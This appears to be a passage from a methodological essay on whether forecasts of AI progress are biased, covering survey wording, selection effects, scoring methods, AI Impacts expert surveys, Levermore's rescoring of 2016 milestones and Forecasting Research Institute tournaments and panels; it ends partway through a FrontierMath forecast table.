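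People who compile forecasts can also leave out one side of a disagreement. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes a bet between Ray Kurzweil and Mitchell Kapor on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. One collection listed Kurzweil's side as a prediction and left out Kapor's. The same collection included several estimates of 70 years from a group whose members had apparently chosen between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". The compilers recorded only the first answer, so the 70-year figure came from the question rather than from what the group believed. A collection that included predictions of the form "not before year Y" could record undershoots, because those predictions fail when progress is faster than expected.

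### People who do not make public forecasts

Even a complete record of forecasts leaves out people who never made one. Commenting on the results for cultured meat, the futurist Anders Sandberg suspected that pessimists are missing from technology forecasts. They may not reply when asked because they think the technology is impossible or irrelevant, or they may find the timescale too uncertain to give a number. He also thought the results were a case of Amara's law, with the predictions wrong about the speed but perhaps not about the eventual outcome. The tally supports the claim about speed but contains no evidence about the eventual outcome.

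AI Impacts adds that people who expect human-level AI within a decade have more reason to write about it than people who expect it in a century, and publishers have more reason to print what they write. Suppose ten people write books about the year 2050, each expecting human-level AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, and the others won't. This bias affects surveys less, because people usually agree to take part before they see the questions and can answer anonymously. From a comparison of public statements with surveys, AI Impacts very roughly estimates that the bias shifts median dates by less than a decade.

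Surveys of AI researchers still have some selection bias, because optimists about AI are more likely to become AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* suggests that this biases their forecasts by decades. If so, researchers' long-range forecasts should be too fast, the opposite of what Amara's law predicts for the long run. But the estimate assumes that the optimists will turn out to be wrong.

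Selection creates an apparent horizon effect when short and long forecasts come from different people. If a reviewer takes one-year forecasts from company leaders and 20-year forecasts from a survey, the leaders' optimism will look like an effect of the short horizon.

### Fast years and long horizons

Among forecasts made at the same time, those with longer horizons resolve later, so a change in the pace of progress can look like an effect of horizon length.

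Suppose that everyone expects scores on a test to rise by 10 points a year. They do so in 2022 and 2023, and then rise by 20 points a year in 2024 and 2025. The level errors are:

| Date of forecast | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Four years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | 0 | 0 | −20 |
| January 2024 | −10 | −20 | Not yet known |

The error comes from the years of fast progress, and a reviewer can see this only by comparing forecasts made on different dates. From the 2022 forecasts alone, a reviewer would conclude that people are accurate at two years and too cautious at four. But once progress had sped up, the two-year forecasts from 2024 were as far off as the four-year forecasts from 2022.

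Even many years of forecasts cannot fully separate the effects of horizon, forecast date and resolution date, because any two of these determine the third. Statisticians have the same problem when they try to separate the effects of a person's age, the current year and the year of birth. *Some simulations of age-period-cohort analysis applying Bayesian regularization* sets out the algebra. A forecast's horizon is its resolution date minus its forecast date. If errors grow by 2 points with each extra year of horizon, one can therefore describe the same data as errors that grow by 2 points for each year later the question resolves and shrink by 2 points for each year later the forecast is made.

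Choosing between these descriptions requires an assumption, such as that forecasters have not become steadily bolder or more cautious over the years. Sudden changes are easier to identify. If errors jump for all forecasts that resolved after 2024, whatever their horizon, the cause is probably something about that period.

Separating the two at horizons of more than ten years would take forecasts from several different decades. niplav, who has analysed the records of two forecasting websites, knew of no large collection of resolved forecasts at that range. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

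### Forty questions that amount to three

When one advance settles many AI questions, their results are correlated. With an average correlation of ρ, n questions carry as much information about bias as this number of independent ones:

Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Forty questions with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones (40 / 12.7). Adding more questions of the same kind barely helps, since 400 would be worth only 3.3.

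Suppose 30 of 40 milestones arrive before their median dates. If the milestones were independent, unbiased forecasts would produce 30 or more early arrivals about once in 900 tries, and the standard error on the share of early arrivals would be 8 percentage points. If the milestones have a correlation of 0.3, the standard error is 28 points. The observed 75% is then less than one standard error from the expected 50%, so it is very weak evidence that the forecasts are biased.

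Forecasters can create such correlation themselves. Paleka and colleagues describe someone who, in 2023, decides who will win the next US presidential election and answers every question about American politics in 2025 on that assumption. If the election is a coin toss, this person is equally likely to have an excellent record or a terrible one, however many questions there are. Someone forecasting AI progress who assumes throughout that larger models will keep improving, or that they will stop, makes a similar bet. Testing for bias therefore requires forecasts on different subjects and from different years, and many questions from one period are a poor substitute.

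### The wording of questions

People give inconsistent forecasts depending on whether they are asked for the probability of an event by a given year or for the year by which the event reaches a given probability. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose organisers asked half of the respondents for probabilities and the other half for years. One question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Among respondents asked for a year, the median forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI within 20 years. Among those asked for a probability, it was 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40.

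If HLMI arrives after 30 years, the same group of researchers will have been ten years too fast on one wording and ten years too slow on the other. The wording can also produce a false horizon effect. Naming a deadline makes forecasts later, so if a reviewer's short forecasts all come from questions that name a deadline and the long ones from questions that ask for a date, the short forecasts will tend to undershoot and the long ones to overshoot, which is the reverse of Amara's law.

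The way a survey's analysts combine the answers can also create a horizon effect. Imagine three experts who give an event a 60%, 5% and 5% chance within five years, and a 99%, 95% and 10% chance within 40. The average is higher than the median at five years (23% against 5%) and lower at 40 (68% against 95%). Adamczewski found this pattern for all six milestones he plotted, and earlier analyses of the survey had used the average. If events then follow the median expert's view, a forecast based on the average will seem to confirm Amara's law, although the pattern comes from averaging people who disagree.

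### Most likely dates, median dates and averages

Some forecasters name the date they consider most likely, called the mode, which can be much earlier than the median. Suppose the median wait for an event is ten years, with a long tail of possible later dates. If the waits follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.8, the mode is 5.3 years and the mean is 13.8. Even if the forecaster has the whole curve right, 79% of such events will come later than the mode. The gap between mode and median is about one year for a two-year median and more than nine years for a 20-year median, so these forecasts appear too early by a larger margin at longer horizons. The title of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, refers to a most likely year, and its writers' median dates were later.

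Averaging date errors causes a similar problem for median forecasts. In the example of the 1,000 milestones, the correct median was 20 years but the average wait was 28.9. A reviewer who waited for every milestone and averaged the date errors would find that a flawless forecaster's dates were 8.9 years too early on average. Lerch and colleagues explain that forecasts of the mean should be scored with squared error and forecasts of the median with absolute error. A reviewer can also avoid the false bias by counting how many events came before their median dates instead of averaging the errors.

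### Disputed outcomes

Deciding what happened can take as much judgement as forecasting it. In 2016, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a miss because the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. That number is a good test of his advice about training, but it doesn't establish whether deep learning became more capable than radiologists.

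Strict resolution rules tend to make forecasters look too fast. Dillon mentions a question on which an AI system met the technical requirements, but nobody had submitted the result to a journal, which the rules required. On other questions, performance didn't improve, apparently because no one had tried. When the sample is small, a single ruling can matter a lot. Forecasters had given five of the 41 date questions at least a 75% chance of resolving by the time of the review, and two had. One of the other three arguably should have, and counting it would have raised the share from 40% to 60%.

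Some questions are never settled. The person who wrote many of the overdue AI questions told Dillon that he would settle up to 40 of them within weeks, but 18 months later he had not done so. If question writers put off the awkward cases, the settled questions will over-represent clear successes and clear failures.

### Where the outcome falls in the forecast

When forecasters assign probabilities to a full range of dates, a reviewer can test for bias by finding the percentile (statisticians call it the probability integral transform) at which each outcome falls. If a forecaster gave an event a 30% chance of happening by the day it happened, the outcome is at the 30th percentile. Over many events, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100.

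For dates, too many outcomes below the 50th percentile mean undershoot, and too many above it mean overshoot. For scores, the reverse holds because a higher outcome means more progress. The test puts two-year and 20-year forecasts on the same scale, so a long tail of late dates can't dominate the result the way it does when one averages errors in years. If Amara's law holds, the percentiles of dates will cluster above 50 at short horizons and below 50 at long ones.

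The test also distinguishes bias from overconfidence. If outcomes cluster at both ends of the forecast distribution, the forecaster's ranges were too narrow, but not necessarily too early or too late. Dillon found a similar pattern on 16 numerical questions about AI. Progress was faster than forecast on eight and slower on eight, and only two answers fell in the middle half of the forecast range.

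Scoring by percentile must also account for pending events. In the example with a 20-year median, the milestones that arrived within five years all fall between percentiles 0 and 15.9. Testing these alone against an even spread from 0 to 100 would show a large undershoot. The correct test is whether 15.9% of all the milestones have arrived and whether those that have are spread evenly between 0 and 15.9.

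### Whether revisions are predictable

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, proposed a test that uses successive forecasts of the same event, so it can begin before the outcome is known. A forecaster who says 30% today but expects to say 40% next month already has reason to say 40% now. Good forecasts should therefore change only in response to news, and nobody should be able to predict the next revision from the previous ones.

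Economic forecasters mostly failed this test. In 50 of Nordhaus's 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, revisions tended to go in the same direction as earlier ones. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) had already studied about 1,200 revisions from 1978 to 1982 and found that forecasters absorbed news slowly, as if they disliked large, sudden changes. When each event has only a few forecasts, as in most AI surveys, pooling the revisions for several events makes the test more powerful (Clements 1997, *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*).

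For AI, a long series of revisions towards earlier dates would suggest that forecasters had been too slow and were still catching up. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved 13 years earlier between two surveys a year apart. But one revision cannot show that the next was predictable, and a single acceleration in AI could lead forecasters to revise their answers to many questions at once.

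Looking only at pending events would also bias this test. A milestone with a correct median of 20 years has a 15.9% chance of arriving within five years. If it has not arrived after one year, the correct probability for the same deadline falls to 12.9%. The average across all such milestones stays at 15.9%, because 3.4% of them arrive in the first year and their probability rises to 100%. Among those still pending, however, probabilities fall every year. The median date also moves back by a year each year, so a flawless forecaster will keep saying that the milestone is 20 years away. Looking only at events that have happened creates the opposite bias, because every probability ended at 100%.

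The revision test detects slow learning but can miss a constant bias. Someone who gives an event a 5% chance every year, whatever the news, never revises the forecast, so the test has no predictable revisions to detect. Showing that the 5% was wrong requires comparing the forecasts with outcomes.

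## Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, with largely the same questions each time. It asked when AI would be able to do narrow tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a school essay, and when it would be able to do everything that human workers do. Most of the dates that researchers gave in 2016 for the narrow tasks have now passed, so those forecasts can be tested at horizons of five to ten years.

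### Who answered, and how their answers become one curve

For the first survey, AI Impacts and researchers at Oxford and Yale wrote to 1,634 people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of them, or 21%, replied. In 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the previous year's NeurIPS and ICML authors, and 738 replied, according to the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues). For the 2023 survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 replies from 18,459 authors at six conferences and journals, a response rate of 15%. Each participant received $50. More than 1,000 researchers answered a survey in December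 2024, according to Todd, and AI Impacts published the results in September 2026.

People who don't answer a survey may hold different views from those who do. In 2016, non-respondents had been in the field for longer (11.1 years on average, against 8.6) and had more citations. In 2023, researchers in industry were 61% as likely to reply as researchers in general, and those with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely. The forecasts therefore come disproportionately from academics and less prominent researchers. This may not matter much, because neither experience nor citations predicted when respondents to either survey expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

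Each respondent made three estimates for each of four tasks. Half estimated how many years it would take for the chance that AI could do the task to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance that AI could do it within 10, 20 and 50 years. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a flexible curve for waiting times, to each person's three estimates for a task and then averaged the curves across respondents. The published date is the year when the averaged curve reaches 50%, which can differ from a typical respondent's date.

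### Levermore's scoring of the 2016 milestones

In February 2023, Levermore (2023), of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts for all 32 narrow tasks in the 2016 survey. AI Impacts had told respondents to call a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could do it in less than a year, whether or not it would choose to. Levermore therefore scored the forecasts for the first 5.5 years after the survey and allowed another year for a public demonstration. He used the median answers of the respondents who had named years.

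These respondents gave four of the 32 milestones less than a 10% chance of arriving within 5.5 years, 20 a 10–49% chance, seven a 50–89% chance, and one a chance above 90%. Levermore estimated each milestone's probability by eye, and together his estimates imply that 9.35 milestones should have arrived. He judged that ten had, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The forecast probabilities were therefore too low by about 2 percentage points on average. They would be too high by 7 points if only seven milestones had arrived, and too low by 18 points if 15 had.

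To calculate the Brier score, Levermore rounded each probability down to the nearest figure the researchers had given. This gave 24 milestones a chance of 10% or less, seven a chance of 50%, and winning the World Series of Poker a chance of 90%. Six of the 24 had been reached, along with three of the seven and the poker milestone. The score was 0.21, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. Levermore thinks the shortcuts in his method made the score 5–10% worse.

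He then recalculated the score as if the researchers had given earlier or later dates for every milestone:

| Change to all dates | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times later | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times later | 0.26 or 0.27 (Levermore gives both) |

If the researchers' forecasts had been much too fast or much too slow overall, one of these changes would have improved their score. None did, which is consistent with ten arriving when nine were expected. Over a 5.5-year horizon, the researchers got the general pace about right.

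The researchers were less good at predicting which milestones would be reached. Someone who gave all 32 the same 29% chance, the researchers' average, would have scored 0.22. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the milestones at random and got 0.31, which he took as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled them only once, and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27.

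Levermore noticed that AI had advanced faster in writing text and code than the researchers expected, and more slowly in games and robotics. Ten of the milestones in his table involve playing a game or controlling a robot. Drawing straight lines between the researchers' 10%, 50% and 90% points gives a rough estimate of how many milestones they expected to be reached. They expected about four of these ten, but only poker was reached. They expected about five of the other 22, and nine were reached. The forecasts look unbiased overall because the two errors roughly cancelled.

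This difference could easily be mistaken for Amara's law. Eight milestones had median dates within the 5.5 years. By Levermore's estimates, the researchers expected about five of them to arrive, and four did. They expected about four of the 24 milestones with later dates to arrive, and six did. So the forecasts were slightly too fast for milestones that seemed near and slightly too slow for those that seemed distant. But five of the eight near milestones were in games or robotics, and four of those five did not arrive. The other three, which involved sorting lists, grouping images and answering factual questions, all did. With so few cases, the milestones' subjects explain the pattern at least as well as how far off they were expected to be.

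### Objections to the rulings

Levermore calls his rulings "a little subjective". For instance, he decided that AI had not yet beaten professional testers at all Atari games, although in 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human scores on all 57 games in the usual research collection. Whether 57 games count as all of them is a matter of interpretation. He also had to use judgment in deciding that AI could explain its moves in any computer game in a way that "feels concise and complete to a layman".

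The survey's definition of feasibility causes a more systematic problem, because a laboratory may be able to do something within a year but never try, or may succeed without telling anyone. Levermore counted only public achievements, so he probably missed some milestones that were feasible under that definition. Including them would make the tiny undershoot he found larger. Beating the best human players on new levels of Angry Birds, which AI had not yet done, could be one such milestone, since a large laboratory would gain little from it.

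The 2022 and 2023 surveys raise a different doubt, because AI Impacts asked about all 32 tasks again, whether or not AI could already do them. Respondents who thought a task was already feasible could say so only by answering zero years or a 100% chance, and the fitted curves put every median date after the survey. The combined forecast in late 2023 therefore still gave a future date for writing simple Python programs, which Levermore had ruled feasible that February.

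Many researchers may have disagreed with his rulings. If they were right about even a few, AI had reached fewer than nine milestones and the 2016 forecasts were slightly too fast. Or they may have assumed that any task on the list must still be out of reach. In that case, the 2022 and 2023 forecasts for tasks that AI could already do when the researchers answered will look too slow because of the questionnaire. A fair scoring of the later surveys has to leave those tasks out.

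### The same milestones after ten years

Levermore could use only half of the 2016 answers, because the other half were probabilities for fixed dates, the earliest of which didn't arrive until the middle of 2026. The median probabilities for that date, listed in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), add up to about 13 milestones out of 32. For the respondents who named years instead, straight lines between their median answers give 18 or 19 by the same date. AI Impacts assigned people to the two versions at random, so the difference comes from the wording. For example, the median respondent who was asked for a year gave AI an even chance of composing a US Top 40 song within ten years, while the median respondent who was asked for the probability within ten years gave 27.5%.

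A cautious count puts the number of milestones AI had reached by late 2026 at thirteen, Levermore's ten plus three more. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and its successors can write school essays that would earn high marks and translate between widely spoken languages about as well as an untrained bilingual person. The third added milestone is matching the best entrants in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American undergraduates. AI can almost certainly do this, since Todd reports that by September 2026 it had reached 94% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult problems with known answers.

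Six more milestones are open to dispute. Two are the Atari milestone and proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, but people had posed them, and the theorem milestone requires AI to choose the theorems too, and to do all this routinely and without help. Whether AI can read a text aloud like a voice actor or imitate a new Taylor Swift song depends on which listeners count as experts. Nobody can tell whether a song is "good enough" for the Top 40 until it gets there. It is hard to verify that a model can recognise an object after seeing one picture of it when the object may have been in its training data.

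The table groups the milestones by how far away they were in the combined 2016 forecast. The lower expected figure comes from respondents who gave probabilities, and the higher one from those who named years. The higher figure for arrivals includes the six disputed milestones, and the lower one excludes them.

| Expected wait in 2016 | Milestones | Expected by mid-2026 | Arrived by February 2023 (Levermore) | Arrived by late 2026 |
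|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under five years | 2 | 1.6–1.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Five to ten years | 18 | 8.5–12.2 | 7 | 9–12 |
| Over ten years | 12 | 2.8–4.4 | 2 | 3–6 |
| All | 32 | 12.9–18.5 | 10 | 13–19 |

The number of milestones that arrived was close to the number expected, both overall and in the middle group. Slightly more arrived than expected among those with the longest predicted waits, and slightly fewer among those with the shortest. Amara's law would produce differences in these directions, but they amount to one or two milestones in each group. The count also leaves out robotics tasks such as folding laundry as fast as a shop employee, because robot makers' demonstrations rarely follow the survey's conditions. Counting one or two of these tasks as achieved would shift the balance towards forecasts having been too slow.

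Some individual forecasts were years too late. The combined forecast put the Putnam milestone 33.8 years away, in early 2050, which is more than 23 years after AI reached that level. If AI has also met the theorem milestone, it did so about 33 years ahead of the forecast. AI was expected to make a realistic video of a scene from a new angle by early 2028, but Levermore judged that it could do so by February 2023. AI could write school essays about three years earlier than forecast.

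Angry Birds is the clearest case of AI taking longer than forecast. The combined forecast was that AI would beat the best players by mid-2019, but it had not done so by February 2023. Folding laundry, forecast for early 2022, was also late. So was beating the best players of the strategy game StarCraft 2, forecast for mid-2022, though this is partly disputed. DeepMind's AlphaStar outranked 99.8% of active players in 2019, but the milestone required beating the best players from a video of the screen.

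Some milestones arrived up to three decades earlier than forecast, while those that arrived late did so by a few years, but censoring makes such a difference likely even if the forecasts were unbiased. Censoring does not explain the mathematics forecasts as easily, because the researchers gave the Putnam and theorem milestones only about a 5% chance each of being reached within ten years.

### Milestones from the 2019 and 2023 surveys

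In 2023, AI Impacts added seven tasks, mostly about programming and AI research, to the original 32. The combined forecast gave each of several milestones at least a 50% chance of being reached by 2028. Grace and colleagues name three: building a website that takes payments, working alone from a set of specifications; downloading an open language model and training it further to improve its score on a benchmark; and producing a song that listeners could not tell from a new one by a popular musician.

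The forecast was too slow for the two programming milestones. By April 2026, according to Todd, AI had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a person three hours, and coding agents can now do both jobs. Whether AI has met the song milestone is disputed, for the same reason as in the 2016 list. Nobody yet knows how many of the milestones due by 2028 will be late.

In 2023, the researchers expected it to take 17 years before AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house, 19 before it could do a machine-learning study and write it up, and 27 before it could solve a famous open problem in mathematics. These were among their longest forecasts. AI solved such a mathematics problem in September 2026, three years after the survey.

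Baobao Zhang, who had worked on the 2016 survey, ran another with colleagues in late 2019 and published it in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*. Researchers expected several near-term milestones sooner than they had in 2016. But the combined forecast for human-level machine intelligence, which the survey defined slightly less strictly than HLMI, reached 50% in 2060, almost the same date as in the 2016 survey.

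### How the date for HLMI moved

Grace and colleagues compare the combined forecasts from three of the AI Impacts surveys. The table includes a second question, on "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Year when the combined forecast reaches | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% for HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
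| 50% for HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% for full automation of labour | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% for full automation of labour | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI moved one year in the six years to 2022, and then 13 years, from 2060 to 2047, in the year to 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Among respondents who named years, the change for HLMI was about 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4) even after the analysts trimmed extreme answers. Forecasts for the 32 narrow tasks changed much less, moving one year earlier on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later.

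If researchers were absorbing news about AI too slowly, their revisions would keep going in the same direction. The median date for HLMI moved earlier twice, but the first move was only one year, and changes to the analysts' code and data cleaning alone shifted the 2022 figure by as much, from 2059 to 2060. The other three dates in the table moved four to 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then moved earlier. The surveys therefore provide no good evidence of predictable revisions, although two revisions are too few to rule them out.

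The test also assumes that the same people revise their forecasts, but AI Impacts recruited a new sample each time. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. A moderate change in the mix of respondents could have shifted the combined date by several years without anyone changing their mind. In 2023, the gap between those who had studied in Asia and everyone else was 11 years.

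Adding four new conferences and journals does not seem to explain the jump in 2023, because respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held much the same views as the full sample. The question's two wordings do not explain it either. In 2023, respondents who gave probabilities put HLMI 34 years away and those who named years put it 17 years away, both shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years. So most of the change was probably a real change of opinion in the field, though perhaps partly because new researchers had joined it.

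Zhang and colleagues contacted some of the 2016 respondents again. This group's median date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076 between 2016 and 2019, but the group was small and the change was not statistically significant. Still, these are the only revisions by the same people in any of these surveys, and forecasts across the field moved earlier in the surveys that followed.

Only one of the HLMI dates in the table has passed. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025, and it did not arrive. Events with a 10% chance fail to happen nine times out of ten, so this outcome is almost no evidence for or against bias.

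### All tasks and all jobs

The largest differences in these surveys come from asking about jobs instead of tasks. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, a gap of 69 years. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022. As AI Impacts points out, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because occupations consist of tasks and machines that can do every task can also do every occupation. In 2016, researchers who were asked about jobs even predicted that their own occupation, AI research, would be automated later than other researchers expected machines to do every task.

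The disagreement was just as large for a fixed date. In 2016, the median respondent gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years and full automation of labour a 0.01% chance.

Grace and colleagues do not know why this happens but suggest several reasons. Before the question about all jobs, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about difficult cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have pictured employers replacing workers, although the question was only about what machines could do. Others may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". Also, only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

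Asking about full automation of labour instead of HLMI made the 2023 forecast 69 years later, a difference about five times as large as the change in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023. If machines become able to do every task and every occupation in 2080, the 2023 forecast for HLMI will have been 33 years too early and the forecast for full automation of labour 36 years too late.

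## Expert panels and superforecasters, 2022 to 2026

The 2023 AI Impacts survey paid researchers the same amount regardless of accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two exercises that reward accuracy. Both include superforecasters, who were chosen for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. The first was a tournament in 2022, and enough of its questions have resolved to test forecasts made two to three years ahead. The second is a panel that has answered new questions about once a month since mid-2025. It often forecasts the same quantity for several dates, which lets readers compare the same people's forecasts of that quantity over different horizons.

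### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Some were superforecasters and the others were experts, including specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in groups of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that the incentives rewarded both accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants stopped updating their answers on 31 October, a month before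 OpenAI released ChatGPT.

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants had assigned to four AI results. Three were scores on the benchmarks MATH (competition problems for school students), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). The fourth was gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for the best school mathematicians. The domain experts in the table are people forecasting in their own field.

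| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated all four results, the superforecasters by more. If the figures are the chances of a result at least that good, an unbiased group would average about 50% over many questions. With four independent questions, an average as low as the superforecasters' 9.7% would occur by chance about once in 1,000 times, and one as low as the experts' 24.6% about once in 25. But better language models helped to produce all four results. If the four results count as one piece of evidence, the experts' miss is ordinary, and a miss as large as the superforecasters' happens about one time in ten.

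The median date for an Olympiad gold was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among domain experts, so the date errors were −10 and −5 years. These errors look large partly because the event came early enough to be scored. The chance each group gave to success by 2025 is a fairer test, but both did badly on that too. A forecaster whose median was 13 years away, and who gave success the same chance each year until it happened, would have put about 15% on the first three years. The superforecasters put 2.3% on them. The same calculation for the experts' eight-year median gives 23%, but they put only 8.6% on those years. Both groups expected a late date and were also too confident that an early one would not happen.

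The tournament's participants may have gone wrong partly by expecting too little growth in the inputs to AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares their forecasts of growth in spending on AI training with those of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Superforecasters expected spending to grow by 6–11% a year and experts by 6–20%, while Epoch AI's range was 34–91%. Over three years, annual growth of 11% multiplies spending by 1.4, 34% by 2.4, and 91% by seven. Epoch AI's range is also an estimate, so the comparison cannot measure the participants' error, but it suggests that they expected too little growth, which would make their forecasts too slow at every horizon.

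### Hydrogen and carbon capture

In the same tournament, participants overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median domain expert expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. The median superforecaster also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the median expert expected 0.60 million. They removed 0.01 million tonnes.

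Different domain experts answered the AI and climate questions, but the same superforecasters answered both sets, in the same months and for dates only about half a year apart. Their forecasts were too slow for AI and too fast for hydrogen and carbon capture. Neither a general tendency to expect too much of technology over two or three years nor a general tendency to underestimate it can explain both errors. The superforecasters' temperament, whether cautious or credulous, can't explain both either.

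A defender of Amara's law could reply that the short and long run should be measured from a technology's birth, not from the date of the forecast. On that reading, AI had reached its long run by 2022, after decades of research, while carbon capture was still in its short run. Hydrogen fits this defence poorly, because chemists have been splitting water with electricity since 1800. Anyone using the defence can also choose the birth date after seeing the result.

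The contrast may come more from what the questions measured than from the difference between AI and climate. The AI questions concerned capability, while the climate questions mostly concerned deployment. A benchmark score can jump as soon as a company finishes training a model, but cheaper hydrogen and more captured carbon require companies to build plants, whose costs and schedules can slip. The tournament's two climate results and four closely related AI results are too little evidence to tell these explanations apart, but they are good evidence that the direction of a forecast's error depends on the subject.

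### Simple rules and long-run views

Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the 50th percentile to the 3rd.

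However, individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which gave weak evidence of an advantage over the no-change rule but none over the trend rule. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have failed completely on the Olympiad. The result therefore does not establish that extending a trend is the best way to forecast AI, but the trend rule is a useful standard for judging a panel of experts.

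The organisers also tested whether accurate short-run forecasters held distinctive views about the long run. They sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared the groups' estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This result bears directly on the question, raised in *Forecasting AI Progress*, of whether skill at short horizons carries over to long ones, but it doesn't settle it because nobody knows yet who is right about 2100. Nor can the best short-run forecasters' beliefs be used to identify a more credible view of the long run, since these forecasters disagree with each other as much as everyone else does. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* had treated the tournament's forecasts as the "gold standard" for estimating biological risks, while noting that they could be wrong,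 but the short-run results give little help in choosing among the conflicting long-run forecasts.

### The panel that began in 2025

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts made up of computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and policy specialists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public answer the same five or six questions in each survey. The organisers pay experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for a full year, plus prizes for accuracy and well-argued reasons. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

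For most quantities, panellists estimate the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles. Each question comes with recent data and detailed rules for resolving it. If a question has no objective answer, the organisers plan to ask the panel what happened.

At least one panellist, explaining a forecast about jobs, called the error that Amara's law describes the "easiest trap" in forecasting. Anyone who lowers a near-term forecast to avoid that error will forecast too low if the law does not hold for what they are forecasting.

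### FrontierMath at three horizons

In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, the panel predicted the best score on Epoch AI's FrontierMath at the end of 2025, 2027 and 2030. The best score the panel knew of was 19%, from April 2025. Todd reports that the best score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

The last column of forecasts in the table is a simple straight-line extrapolation. Murphy and colleagues put the best score in June 2024 at 1%, so it had risen by about 1.8 points a month, and the column assumes it would keep rising at that rate.

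| Target date | Median expert (25% and 75% points) | Median member of the public | Straight line | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 31% (23–41%) | 27% | 34% | 40% |
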